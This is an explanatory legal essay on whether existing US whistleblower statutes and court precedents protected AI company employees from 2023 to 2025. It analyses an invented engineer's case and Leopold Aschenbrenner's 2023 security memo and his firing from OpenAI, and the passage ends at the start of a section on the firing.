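# How existing US whistleblower law applied to AI company insiders, 2023–2025

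## The laws an AI employee could use, and five questions that decide a case

Whistleblower law forbids employers to punish workers for reporting wrongdoing. It became an issue for the US AI industry between 2023 and 2025, when several employees warned about weak security, unsafe products or illegal conduct at their companies. The companies fired some of them and pressed others to promise silence. No US statute then in force dealt specifically with AI workers. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, reached the Senate in May 2025 but was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch published *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. California passed an AI safety law with whistleblower provisions in September 2025, but it did not take effect until January 2026. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower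 Protections* (2025) that late amendments had narrowed the group of workers who qualify.

AI company employees who spoke up between 2023 and 2025 depended on general law, most of which legislators wrote with other industries in mind. Few of the disputes reached a judgment, so we can mostly only estimate whether the law would have protected these employees, based on the wording of the statutes and on precedents about a nightclub, an aircraft parts maker and a real estate trust.

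### Employment at will and its exceptions

Under the American rule of employment at will, either side may end a job at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or a specific law provides otherwise. Every state except Montana follows some version of this rule. Ordinarily, then, an AI company may lawfully fire a researcher because her manager is tired of hearing that the next model is unsafe. To challenge the firing, a whistleblower has to find a law that forbids firing her for that reason.

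Congress has never written a general law of that kind for private companies. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees. For everyone else, Congress has legislated industry by industry and subject by subject. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts over fifty other federal statutes with whistleblower provisions. The statutes in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) differ widely. A school authority may not fire a person for reporting an asbestos violation, no matter who receives the report. Employees and contractors who suspect an antitrust violation are protected if they tell the federal government or a supervisor. Under the 2009 stimulus act, a worker at a firm that received stimulus money could report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"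 connected with that money, even if no one had broken a law.

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Railroad workers and food-plant workers have statutes of their own, but technology workers do not. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* suggests that technology workers look to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act or the Occupational Safety and Health Act "where appropriate". The latter rarely fits an AI case because it concerns hazards to the workers themselves, and not dangers to the public such as a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

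### The five questions

Because the laws differ so much, "was she protected?" has no single answer. It has one answer per law. Five questions settle each of them, and it is worth taking them in order, since one "no" is enough to end the claim under that law:

1. Is the employer covered? Some laws bind every employer, others only companies with publicly traded securities.
2. Is the person covered? Employees usually are. Contractors, managers and people who have already left may not be.
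3. Is the subject covered? One law may reach any suspected illegality, another only fraud on investors.
4. Is the recipient covered? The same words can have protection when an employee says them to a regulator and none when she says them to a reporter.
5. Did the report cause the punishment? An employer may still fire a whistleblower for something else.

The punishment in the last question is called retaliation, which means firing, demoting or otherwise punishing a worker because of a report. A protected report is one for which the law forbids retaliation. Whether a report is protected depends on its subject, its recipient and what the worker believed. Most of the statutes require a reasonable belief, meaning the worker must have had good grounds to think the company broke a law, even if it did not.

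### Section 1102.5(b) of the California Labor Code

Most companies that build the largest AI models have their headquarters in California, and the Institute for Law & AI ranks California Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024) above every other existing protection for their staff. The law has existed in some form since 1984. Subdivision (b) states the main rule in a single sentence of well over a hundred words, and nearly every phrase in it has mattered to some plaintiff.

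The rule binds "an employer, or any person acting on behalf of the employer". It applies to companies of any size, whether or not their shares trade on an exchange, so it covers a private AI start-up in San Francisco as fully as Google. It protects "an employee". The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2023), the standard jury instruction for these cases, states that a plaintiff must prove that status. This requirement can exclude a genuine outside contractor.

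The statute protects employees who disclose information. It also forbids retaliation "because the employer believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information". A company therefore breaks the rule if it fires someone because it suspects she is about to call a regulator, even if she never does.

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or a breach of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The law can be in any field, from securities to building codes. She does not have to cite a law, or even say that one was broken, because a California appeals court held in *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019) that it is enough to pass on the information and reasonably believe that it shows something unlawful. Her motives do not matter either. But under the jury instruction, a report of policies that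 the employee thinks "merely unwise, wasteful, gross misconduct, or the like" is not protected. This limit is the most important part of California whistleblower law for AI staff, because much of what worried them in these years was conduct they thought reckless but could not call illegal.

The permitted recipients are a government or law enforcement agency, "a person with authority over the employee", and a colleague with authority "to investigate, discover, or correct the violation". Testimony to a public body holding an inquiry also counts. The list does not include journalists or the general public.

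The two internal recipients were added by a 2013 amendment. Before then the subdivision protected only reports to government, so it did not cover an employee who went to her boss first, as most people do. Even after the amendment, some courts doubted that it protected an employee who complained to the person responsible for the violation. The California Supreme Court settled that point in May 2023 in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* A bartender told the owner of a nightclub that he owed her wages for three shifts. By her account, which the courts accepted because the club never appeared, he fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The court of appeal had ruled against her because it thought an employee cannot "disclose" something to a person who already knows it. Justice Liu, writing for a unanimous court, rejected that reading. He reasoned that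 to disclose can mean to bring something into the open, and that the statute protects a report to a colleague with power to correct a violation, whatever that colleague already knew. The 2023 edition of the jury instruction still cites the older, narrower view, so it is a poor guide on this point. The ruling helps AI employees because a safety researcher's manager has usually seen the same test results she has.

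Under the subdivision's closing phrase, all this applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Companies in other settings have argued that an auditor who reports a problem is just doing her job and so is not a whistleblower. That argument is not available in California. The law therefore covers the red-teamers (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), evaluators and security engineers whom a company hires to look for problems with a model, and who are the most likely to find them.

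On the fifth question, the employee has to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The burden of proof then moves to the employer.

Subdivision (a) also bars company policies that prevent such reports. Subdivision (c) protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity, but only if the activity is actually illegal, which the judge decides. A reasonable but mistaken belief that it is illegal is not enough. A company that loses may owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, and the court may make it pay her lawyers. Under subdivision (g), the section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". This is awkward for the AI industry because much of what a researcher could use as evidence, such as evaluation results, training methods and the details of a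 security hole, is at least arguably a trade secret. A separate federal immunity covers some confidential disclosures of trade secrets to the government or a lawyer.

### Four other routes

**The public policy claim.** Courts created this claim without a statute. It lets an employee sue for wrongful discharge when a firing violates a fundamental public policy. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) counts 44 states with some version of it. It applies to private employers generally and protects more against firing than against lesser retaliation. In California, the policy must be based on a constitution, statute or regulation and must benefit the public, not just the employer and employee. The leading example is *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), in which an inspector at an aircraft parts maker lost his job after complaining to his superiors that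 the firm was shipping defective parts. Section 1102.5(b) did not yet cover internal reports, but the state supreme court let his public policy claim proceed because federal air-safety regulations supported it. An AI engineer who made the same kind of complaint about a model in 2024 would have had no equivalent regulations to rely on. The Institute for Law & AI is slightly more hopeful, noting that whistleblowing often qualifies where it increases public safety, though employees can seldom predict the outcome. Wilson and colleagues find that courts have required a specific statutory violation, and their view seems closer to the cases, at least in California. The claim is useful alongside section 1102.5 but will rarely succeed where that section does not cover the subject of the complaint.

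**Sarbanes-Oxley section 806.** Congress passed this ban on retaliation in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The text is reproduced in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* by OSHA, the Labor Department agency that receives the complaints. It covers companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and subsidiaries whose finances appear in the parent's accounts. It also forbids retaliation by these companies' contractors, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the Supreme Court read it to protect some of the contractors' own employees. A protected report must concern one of six subjects: mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, or breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders. Employees can report to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor, so an internal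 report is enough. An employer cannot make its staff waive these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration. For most AI insiders of the period, the obstacle was the first question, whether the law covered their employer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were privately held, and their staff had only an untested argument under the contractor provision. The law did cover AI employees at Microsoft, Meta and Google, provided their report concerned one of the six subjects.

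**The Dodd-Frank anti-retaliation provision.** This statute of 2010 pays better. A winning employee gets twice her lost wages with interest, and she can go straight to federal court. It also forbids retaliation by any "employer", with no requirement that the company be listed, and a private company that sells shares to investors can break the securities laws like any other. The restriction lies in a definition. The U.S. Code reserves the protection for a "whistleblower", and defines that as someone who provides information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the SEC. Paul Somers found out what this meant. By his account he told senior management at Digital Realty Trust that his supervisor had removed internal controls, and the company fired him for it. He had not gone to the SEC, and he had let the Sarbanes-Oxley remedy go unused. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* recounts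 how he and the federal government argued that the definition would gut the protection and make it depend on the accident of who else had heard the complaint. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) all nine justices ruled against him. Congress had defined the word, and its aim was to get people to tell the SEC. The Court did leave room for an employee who reports both ways, even if the company punishes her for the internal report, and it thought this would be common: about 80 percent of those who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had first reported inside their companies, according to Vanatko (2018), in *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*. But the report to the SEC has to come before the firing. (A companion regulation, Rule 21F-17, forbids anyone to impede such reports.)

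The **National Labor Relations Act** of 1935 covers most private employers and protects employees whether or not they have a union. It bars employers from punishing employees for "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". The employee must act with colleagues or on their behalf, and the activity must bear on pay or working conditions. The Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors, who at an AI company can include a researcher who runs a team and has a say in hiring. Employees can raise such concerns with an unusually wide range of recipients, including coworkers, agencies and sometimes the press. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, refused to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were speaking up for the residents and not for themselves. A group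 of engineers worried about what a model may do to the public is in much the same position. The group would have a far better case if it were protesting against a ban on employees discussing their own working conditions.

| Route | Employer | Person | Subject | Recipient | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5(b) | Any in California | Employee | Suspected breach of any statute, rule or regulation | Government, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct | Contributing factor |
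| Public policy claim (California) | Any private employer | Employee who loses the job | Fundamental policy found in a constitution, statute or regulation | Government or the employer | Substantial motivating reason |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 | Listed companies, their subsidiaries, some contractors | Employee | Listed frauds and SEC rules | Federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | Contributing factor |
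| Dodd-Frank | Any | Someone who has reported to the SEC | Securities violations | SEC, before the punishment | "Because of" the report |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private employers | Employee, but no supervisors | Pay and working conditions, raised with or for colleagues | Wide, including coworkers | Motivating factor |

### One engineer, two conversations

Suppose that an engineer tests models for a privately held AI company in San Francisco. She finds that a new model, after a little coaxing, will plan a workable attack on an electricity network. She tells her manager that it is dangerous and that the company should not release it. A week later the company fires her. (The example is invented, and so are the answers, in the sense that no court has given them.)

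In the first version, nobody has broken a law. No statute required the company to run the test or forbade it to release a model that failed. Section 1102.5(b) covers both her and her employer. Her manager is a proper recipient even though he had already seen the results, and it does not matter that testing was her job. Her claim fails on the subject of her report, because she believed the release was dangerous and the statute requires a belief that it was unlawful. A lawyer might later find a broad criminal law that arguably fits, but that helps little if she had no reason to think the release was illegal when she spoke. The public policy claim also fails on the subject, because it has no statute or regulation to rest on. Section 806 does not cover her employer, and Dodd-Frank covers neither the subject of her report nor its recipient. The National Labor Relations Act does not protect her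 because she acted alone and her concern was the safety of strangers.

None of the five routes gives her a claim, even though most people would want her to make this report. This results from how California drafted its statute, and other legislatures have drafted theirs differently. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Bullock and Arnold cite an Illinois law that protects an employee's good-faith belief that an activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". If the same engineer had worked in Chicago in 2025, she would have had a serious case.

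The analysis changes if the company's sales staff have told electric utilities in writing that the model passed the attack test, the utilities are paying for it on that basis, and the engineer tells her manager, "We told the customers it passed, and it failed." California law forbids false advertising, federal law forbids deceptive trade practices, and a lie told by email to get a customer's money can be wire fraud. She doesn't have to name any of these laws. Her complaint now concerns a subject that section 1102.5(b) covers, and probably one that the public policy claim covers too, because the laws against deceiving buyers protect the public.

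Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, are less confident about a similar case, in which a company finds its model capable of devastating cyberattacks, releases it anyway and misrepresents the test results in public statements. They call the illegality of this "highly uncertain" and doubt that an employee who reported it to the government would have any legal recourse. The invented engineer is in a better position, partly because a specific false statement to a paying customer is much closer to ordinary fraud than a rosy public announcement is. Section 1102.5(b) also requires only that she had reasonable cause to believe the company's conduct was illegal, not that it actually was, which leaves room for uncertainty about the law. Even the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example may have had more legal recourse than they suggest.

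Her case depends heavily on what she said. If she knew about the sales emails but told her manager only that the model was dangerous, the company can argue that she disclosed a risk but not a violation, which would leave her in the same position as in the first version.

The outcome under federal law barely changes. Section 806 still does not protect her because the company is private. If its shares were listed, Section 806 would protect her because it covers reports of wire fraud made to a supervisor, though some courts have required a link to shareholders that the text does not plainly demand. Dodd-Frank does not protect her in either case, because she had told her manager and not the SEC when the company fired her, and a later report to the SEC would not change that.

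The fifth question arises only in the second version. The week between the conversation and the firing suggests a connection, but the company will have another explanation, perhaps that she missed deadlines or copied files she should not have. The case then depends on emails, performance reviews and who knew what on which day.

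## The security memo sent to OpenAI's board in 2023: was it a protected report?

Like the engineer in the invented example, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a serious warning about a danger that may not have been illegal. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He gave his account of the episode to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, some weeks after OpenAI fired him.

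He said he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign spies. He feared they would steal the company's main algorithmic secrets, which are its methods for building better models, and its model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and "a couple of members of leadership", who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members.

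He said he learned within days that the company's leaders were very unhappy that he had gone to the board, which had apparently pressed them about security. The human resources department gave him an official warning for going to the board. By his account, someone in that department told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. He conceded that he probably had not been at his most diplomatic. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking a different document, and he says the company told him it was firing him rather than warning him again because of the earlier warning.

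OpenAI's spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. In her statement, which *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* (Hollingworth, 2024) quotes at length, she neither confirmed nor denied the warning.

### One security incident or two

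Bourgeois was answering questions about a breach that the Times had uncovered. In July 2024 the newspaper reported, citing two unnamed people, that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The Malaysian daily The Star reprinted the report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and, according to the version in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private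 individual with no link to a foreign government.

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after this breach. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, wrote that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send it. By his own account, Aschenbrenner wrote the memo first, the incident came a few weeks later, and he then went to the board. Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it "before he joined the company".

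These accounts cannot all describe the same event. If the forum breach happened before Aschenbrenner joined, he cannot have written an internal memo a few weeks before it. One detail in his interview supports OpenAI's dating. He told Patel that the company fired him just before his "cliff", the date when a new employee's first equity vests. That is usually a year after they start, which would mean he joined no earlier than about April 2023, after the forum breach.

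He may have meant another incident. A footnote to Patel's transcript suggests this, stating that an item once linked at this passage "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to", but it does not identify the right one. The Times reporters, who wrote that he had "alluded to the breach" on the podcast, may have matched his remark to the only incident they knew about. Alternatively, he may have misremembered the order.

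The confusion matters legally because more laws would be relevant if a second incident exposed customers' personal data, and nobody has publicly described what it exposed. The dates matter too, because some of the laws that look most relevant to AI security did not exist for most of 2023. The accounts show only that the memo reached the board some time between the spring and the end of that year.

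### Are directors "a person with authority over the employee"?

No court has ruled on whether section 1102.5(b) protected the memo, so any answer is an estimate. OpenAI was a private employer in San Francisco and Aschenbrenner was its employee, so the statute covered both. It is less clear whether the memo's recipients qualify under the statute.

The leaders who read the memo first were almost certainly proper recipients, but by his account OpenAI warned him for sending it to the board. If directors are not proper recipients, the company punished him for the only disclosure of the memo that the law did not protect, and its leaders' earlier praise would not help him.

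The statute's other internal recipient is a colleague with power to investigate or correct the violation, and most of the directors did not qualify because they were not employees. Fortune (2023) listed the board's members just after it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, that November: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Aschenbrenner has not said which directors he wrote to. Sutskever would easily qualify because he was a senior employee who helped lead the superalignment team. An outsider would qualify only by having authority over Aschenbrenner.

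OpenAI could argue that no outside director had such authority, because a board acts by voting and a single director cannot direct a researcher's daily work. That argument fairly describes ordinary corporate practice, but it is hard to reconcile with the statute. Subdivision (a) of the California Labor Code section lists "a person" with authority and "another employee" with power to investigate as separate recipients. Because the legislature wrote "a person" for the first and "another employee" for the second, it presumably did not mean to limit the first to employees.

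The nightclub case, *Kolla's*, also helps him. Justice Liu treated the club's owner as a person with authority over the bartender, and said that courts should read the Labor Code liberally in favour of employees. He gave weight to the legislature's declaration in 2013 that workers should be able "to report concerns to their employers". It would be odd if that excluded an employer's directors. The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, as Silicon UK notes, and showed its authority over the staff when it fired the chief executive. A California court would probably accept the directors as recipients of a protected report, although *Kolla's* did not decide the point.

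### What the board already knew

*Kolla's* held that a person can disclose information the recipient already has. OpenAI therefore could not successfully argue that Aschenbrenner disclosed nothing, even if it is right that the board had heard about the breach before he joined. The court also disapproved *Mize-Kurzman*, a 2012 appeals decision, on this point. Liu pointed out that California requires people selling a house to "disclose" features the buyer can see, such as an oven or a gazebo.

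Liu's practical argument fits OpenAI even better. If the law protected only those who report something new, an employee who knew that a colleague had already complained would have a reason to keep quiet, and the employer would lose the corroboration. Several OpenAI employees reportedly worried about security after the breach, and the rule Liu rejected would have protected only the first of them to speak up.

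Knowing about a breach is different from knowing that security is still weak. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". Aschenbrenner's complaint was about the company's security in general, so fixing one flaw does not answer it.

Another passage in the same judgment is much worse for him. A lawyer appointed by the court to argue the employer's side warned that a broad reading would turn everyday workplace quarrels into whistleblower cases. Liu replied that the employee's belief in a violation must be objectively reasonable, which excludes reports that involve only disagreements over "discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics" and the like. How much a company spends on guarding its own secrets looks very much like a discretionary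 decision, unless a law removes that discretion.

### Which law could weak security have broken?

In 2023 no US law set a security standard specifically for AI companies' model weights. Aschenbrenner did not have to name a law in his memo, but his belief in a violation could be reasonable only if a person in his position could have had an existing law in mind.

California's **data-breach notification law** was in force throughout the period. It requires a business to notify residents when an unauthorised person acquires certain kinds of their personal information, such as a name together with a social security number, or an email address with its password. A companion statute requires reasonable security for such information. Model weights and forum discussions about how to train a model are not personal information in this sense, so on the reported facts OpenAI had no duty under this law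 to notify anyone of the forum breach. It could have had a duty if there was a second incident that exposed user accounts.

Congress had also passed a broader reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. In TechTarget's June 2024 article *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, a group that defends whistleblowers, points out that this act has no section protecting them. That gap matters less for a Californian, since section 1102.5(b) protects reports about violations of any federal statute. The real obstacle is that the duty to report depended on a detailed rule, which the federal cybersecurity agency did not propose until April 2024, after the memo was sent.

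**Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act** is more promising. It forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission has long used it against companies that protect customers' data poorly. Fortune reported in November 2023 that the agency was already investigating OpenAI over its scraping of public data and the false information its chatbot produced. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Unfairness is hard to argue when a spy steals model weights, because the direct victim is the company and the injury to consumers would come later, through somebody else's actions.

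Deception is easier to argue if the memo went to the board after 21 July 2023. On that day OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. A company that breaks a public promise about security may be deceiving the public, and Aschenbrenner could say that he had disclosed a broken promise.

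OpenAI would have good answers. It had promised to invest in security, and a company can invest a great deal and still be vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. Its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that it had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. The FTC also asks whether a misleading claim is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do, and few people choose a chatbot by how well its maker guards the weights. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he had pressed leadership to keep its public commitments, but he said this was in "other discussions" and did not connect it with the memo.

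**Export controls** seem to match his concern about China most closely. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, but its control list had no entry for model weights in 2023. A January 2025 rule added one, but in May, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Export law also mainly governs what a company sends abroad or releases to foreign nationals, and a company has not, in any ordinary sense, exported what a foreign spy steals from it.

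Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first federal measure to deal directly with the security of model weights. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until late January 2024, to require developers of the most powerful models to report, among other things, the physical and cybersecurity measures they took to protect the weights. When the memo was sent in 2023, the order therefore either did not exist or did not yet bind OpenAI. Even after January, the duty was only to report the measures accurately, so a company with very poor security would have complied if it described that security honestly. A memo in the spring of 2024 saying that OpenAI had misled the government in such a report would have had a strong case under section 1102.5(b), but the 2023 memo came before any such report was required.

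Throughout this period, the directors of OpenAI's parent, a Delaware nonprofit, owed it duties of care and loyalty. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) benefits humanity. A board that ignored a serious warning about the nonprofit's most valuable asset might have breached those duties. Patel made a similar point when he said it was odd to treat the board almost as an outsider, since its job was to keep the company to its mission.

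The argument has two weaknesses. First, these duties come largely from court decisions, while section 1102.5(b) refers to statutes, rules and regulations. Second, the directors could hardly have failed to act on a warning before they received it. Aschenbrenner was giving them information they needed to do their job, and by his account they used it to press management about security, as careful directors would.

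So the FTC Act is the best candidate, but only if the memo reached the board after 21 July and recognisably complained that OpenAI was not doing what it had told the public. Nothing in Aschenbrenner's published account suggests that he thought the problem was illegal. He spoke to Patel about foreign theft and the national interest. This weakens the case for protection, because Liu wrote in *Kolla's* that the statute does not protect employees who do not believe that their information shows a violation. Based on what Aschenbrenner has said about the memo, it was probably not a protected report under section 1102.5(b), though its wording could change this assessment.

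### The public policy claim: Foley and Green

A public policy claim requires a firing, so the warning alone could not support one. If the memo contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal, he would have to show that firing someone for such a memo violates a fundamental public policy. Two California cases help define what meets that standard.

In the Supreme Court of California's *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988), Daniel Foley managed the Los Angeles branch of a computer services company. He learned that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer, a bank. In January 1983 he told a vice president, because he thought the company would want to know. By his account the vice president told him to forget what he had heard. In March the company forced him out, a few days after paying him a merit bonus. He lost his public policy claim because, in the court's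 view, his report served only the private interest of his employer. (The court let him continue with a separate claim that the company had broken an implied promise not to fire him without good cause.)

A footnote in the judgment offers a useful test, which treats the subject as private if the employer and employee could lawfully have agreed in advance that he would not pass on this kind of information. An agreement to keep quiet about a colleague's past would have been valid, but an agreement to fix prices would not.

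OpenAI could argue that the memo fails this test because model weights and training methods are company property. On this view, the company may decide how to protect them and who should discuss their security with the board, and it bears the loss if they are stolen. Aschenbrenner could respond that other people would be harmed too. According to the Times, some employees feared that China could steal technology that might eventually endanger national security. The court rejected Foley's claim because his report served only his employer, and a warning about foreign espionage has a much stronger claim to public importance than a rumor about a supervisor, even a true one.

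The policy must also be "tethered to" a specific constitutional or statutory provision, as the court held in a 1992 case, *Gantt v. Sentry Insurance*. The court reasoned, there and in later cases, that judges should not make up public policy from their own preferences and that employers should have fair notice of what they can be sued for.

The Supreme Court of California's *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998) shows how loose the required link between an employee's complaint and a specific law can be. Richard Green, the aircraft parts inspector, complained for two years but could not name a statute that barred his firm from shipping parts that had failed inspection. He first cited the whole Federal Aviation Act, and the court of appeal found the relevant regulations through its own research. Those regulations required the aircraft manufacturer, Boeing, to set up inspection systems, and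 Ralee was only a supplier. The Supreme Court still let Green's suit proceed, reasoning that no sensible parts maker could read the rules and think itself free to supply defective parts. Green also did not have to prove an actual violation, since "reasonably based suspicions" were enough.

This generous standard does little for an AI employee who has no safety regulations to cite. Aschenbrenner could cite the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign government. The Act certainly expresses a public policy against stealing model weights, but it would be a considerable stretch to read it as a policy against firing employees who complain about their company's lax security.

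Executive Order 14110 helps him slightly more with the public policy claim than it did under section 1102.5(b), because the policy must exist when the employer fires the worker. By April 2024 the order had been in force for over five months, and it treated the security of model weights as a national concern. It also relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, for its reporting requirements. A creative lawyer would argue that the order is a regulation in the sense of *Green*. But it required information about security without setting a minimum standard for it, so a court would have to infer the policy that mattered most.

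OpenAI's own promises cannot support this claim. The court in *Green* repeated its earlier ruling that the claim "is not a vehicle for enforcement of an employer's internal policies" or of its agreements with others. As promises, the White House commitments have no more force here than a company handbook, though they might support a claim of deception under the FTC Act.

A California court would probably have dismissed Aschenbrenner's claim because he could not point to a suitable law. The question is closer than under section 1102.5(b), mainly because *Green* allows a looser match between the rule and the employer's conduct.

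### Kohn and Rapp on dangers that break no law

Not every whistleblower lawyer would accept that estimate. Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers at the Washington firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, told TechTarget that the public policy exception, in California and most other states, can cover the possible effects of AI. An employee need not prove an actual violation. Kohn thinks a developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact" should be protected. By that standard Aschenbrenner had a good case, since a hostile government stealing powerful AI systems is presumably the sort of catastrophe Kohn has in mind.

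Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, was more pessimistic in the same article. He thought an employee who raises problems with AI would have "little protection" at the federal level unless a statute covers the subject. In his example, a company lies to its investors about the risks of its AI. An employee might be protected for reporting the fraud, but she would not be protected for reporting the catastrophic risk itself.

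Kohn was talking about state courts and Rapp about federal statutes, so they disagree less than they seem to. Rapp is right about federal law, but his investor example needs a further condition, because the Dodd-Frank protection he mentions covers only people who have reported to the SEC, and Aschenbrenner had reported to the board. Employees of listed companies have broader protection when they raise investor concerns, as Attaullah Baig later tried to show with his complaints about security at Meta.

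Kohn is right that California does not require proof of a violation, but a danger isn't necessarily enough by itself. The suspicions in *Green* had to concern something that a law addressed. Kohn's broader view has some support in *Foley*, where the court described earlier cases as protecting employees who disclose "illegal, unethical, or unsafe practices" and left open whether public policy could come from sources other than legislation. Four years later, *Gantt* resolved that question against the broader view. Two of the seven justices dissented even in *Green*, where passenger safety was at stake and federal regulations already existed, so the same court seems unlikely to have gone further for a danger that no legislature had yet addressed. Kohn's advice may be sounder in states whose courts take a looser view of public policy, and the California judges noted that states differ considerably.

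The Institute for Law & AI says the most important gap in section 1102.5 is that it doesn't protect people who report dangers that break no law, and wants any federal AI statute to protect them. Other states already had laws in 2023 that protected such reports, though none was written for AI.

### The same memo in a New York office

New York is one of those states. Section 740 of its Labor Law, which the legislature broadened effective January 2022, forbids retaliation against an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about a practice that she reasonably believes is illegal. It also protects her if she reasonably believes that the practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it breaks no law. Section 740 would not have covered Aschenbrenner at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, but it might have covered a colleague who sent the same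 memo from New York.

Under New York law, the colleague would have a little more trouble showing that an outside director was a qualifying recipient. The statute defines a supervisor as someone within the employer's organisation who can direct the employee's work, or who has managerial authority to correct the violation. Outside directors oversee managers but do not usually manage anything themselves, so OpenAI could contest this point more seriously than in California. Sutskever would still be a safe recipient. The statute's definition of retaliation includes threats and penalties short of dismissal, which would make the official warning easier to challenge.

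As for the memo's subject matter, it would no longer be necessary to identify a broken law, and the argument would be about how dangerous a stolen model was in 2023. OpenAI would say that the danger was neither substantial nor specific. It could cite its own studies and those of its rival Anthropic, which, according to the Times report in The Star, found AI not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the newspaper in 2024 that if its latest technology were stolen, society would probably not be greatly harmed. She said the theft might speed something up for a bad actor later on, but called this "really speculative".

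The colleague would reply that the statute requires a reasonable belief, and that many serious people shared it. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, said at an event in Silicon Valley that even unlikely worst cases deserve serious attention if their impact would be high. Her argument better supports calling the danger "substantial" than calling it "specific". A memo would have a reasonable chance of protection if it described how a named kind of attacker could take a particular model, and what harm the attacker could then do to the public with it. A general warning about China and the arrival of superintelligence would be much weaker, and Aschenbrenner's public description of his memo does not settle which kind it was.

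## The firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024: proving the cause, and the time to sue

Aschenbrenner's memo was probably not a protected report under section 1102.5(b), though neither he nor OpenAI has published it. Even if a court found that the memo was protected, he would still have to prove that it helped cause his dismissal, which OpenAI denies.

### What each side gives as the reason

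The Information was first to report, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. The outlet did not know what either man was alleged to have leaked.

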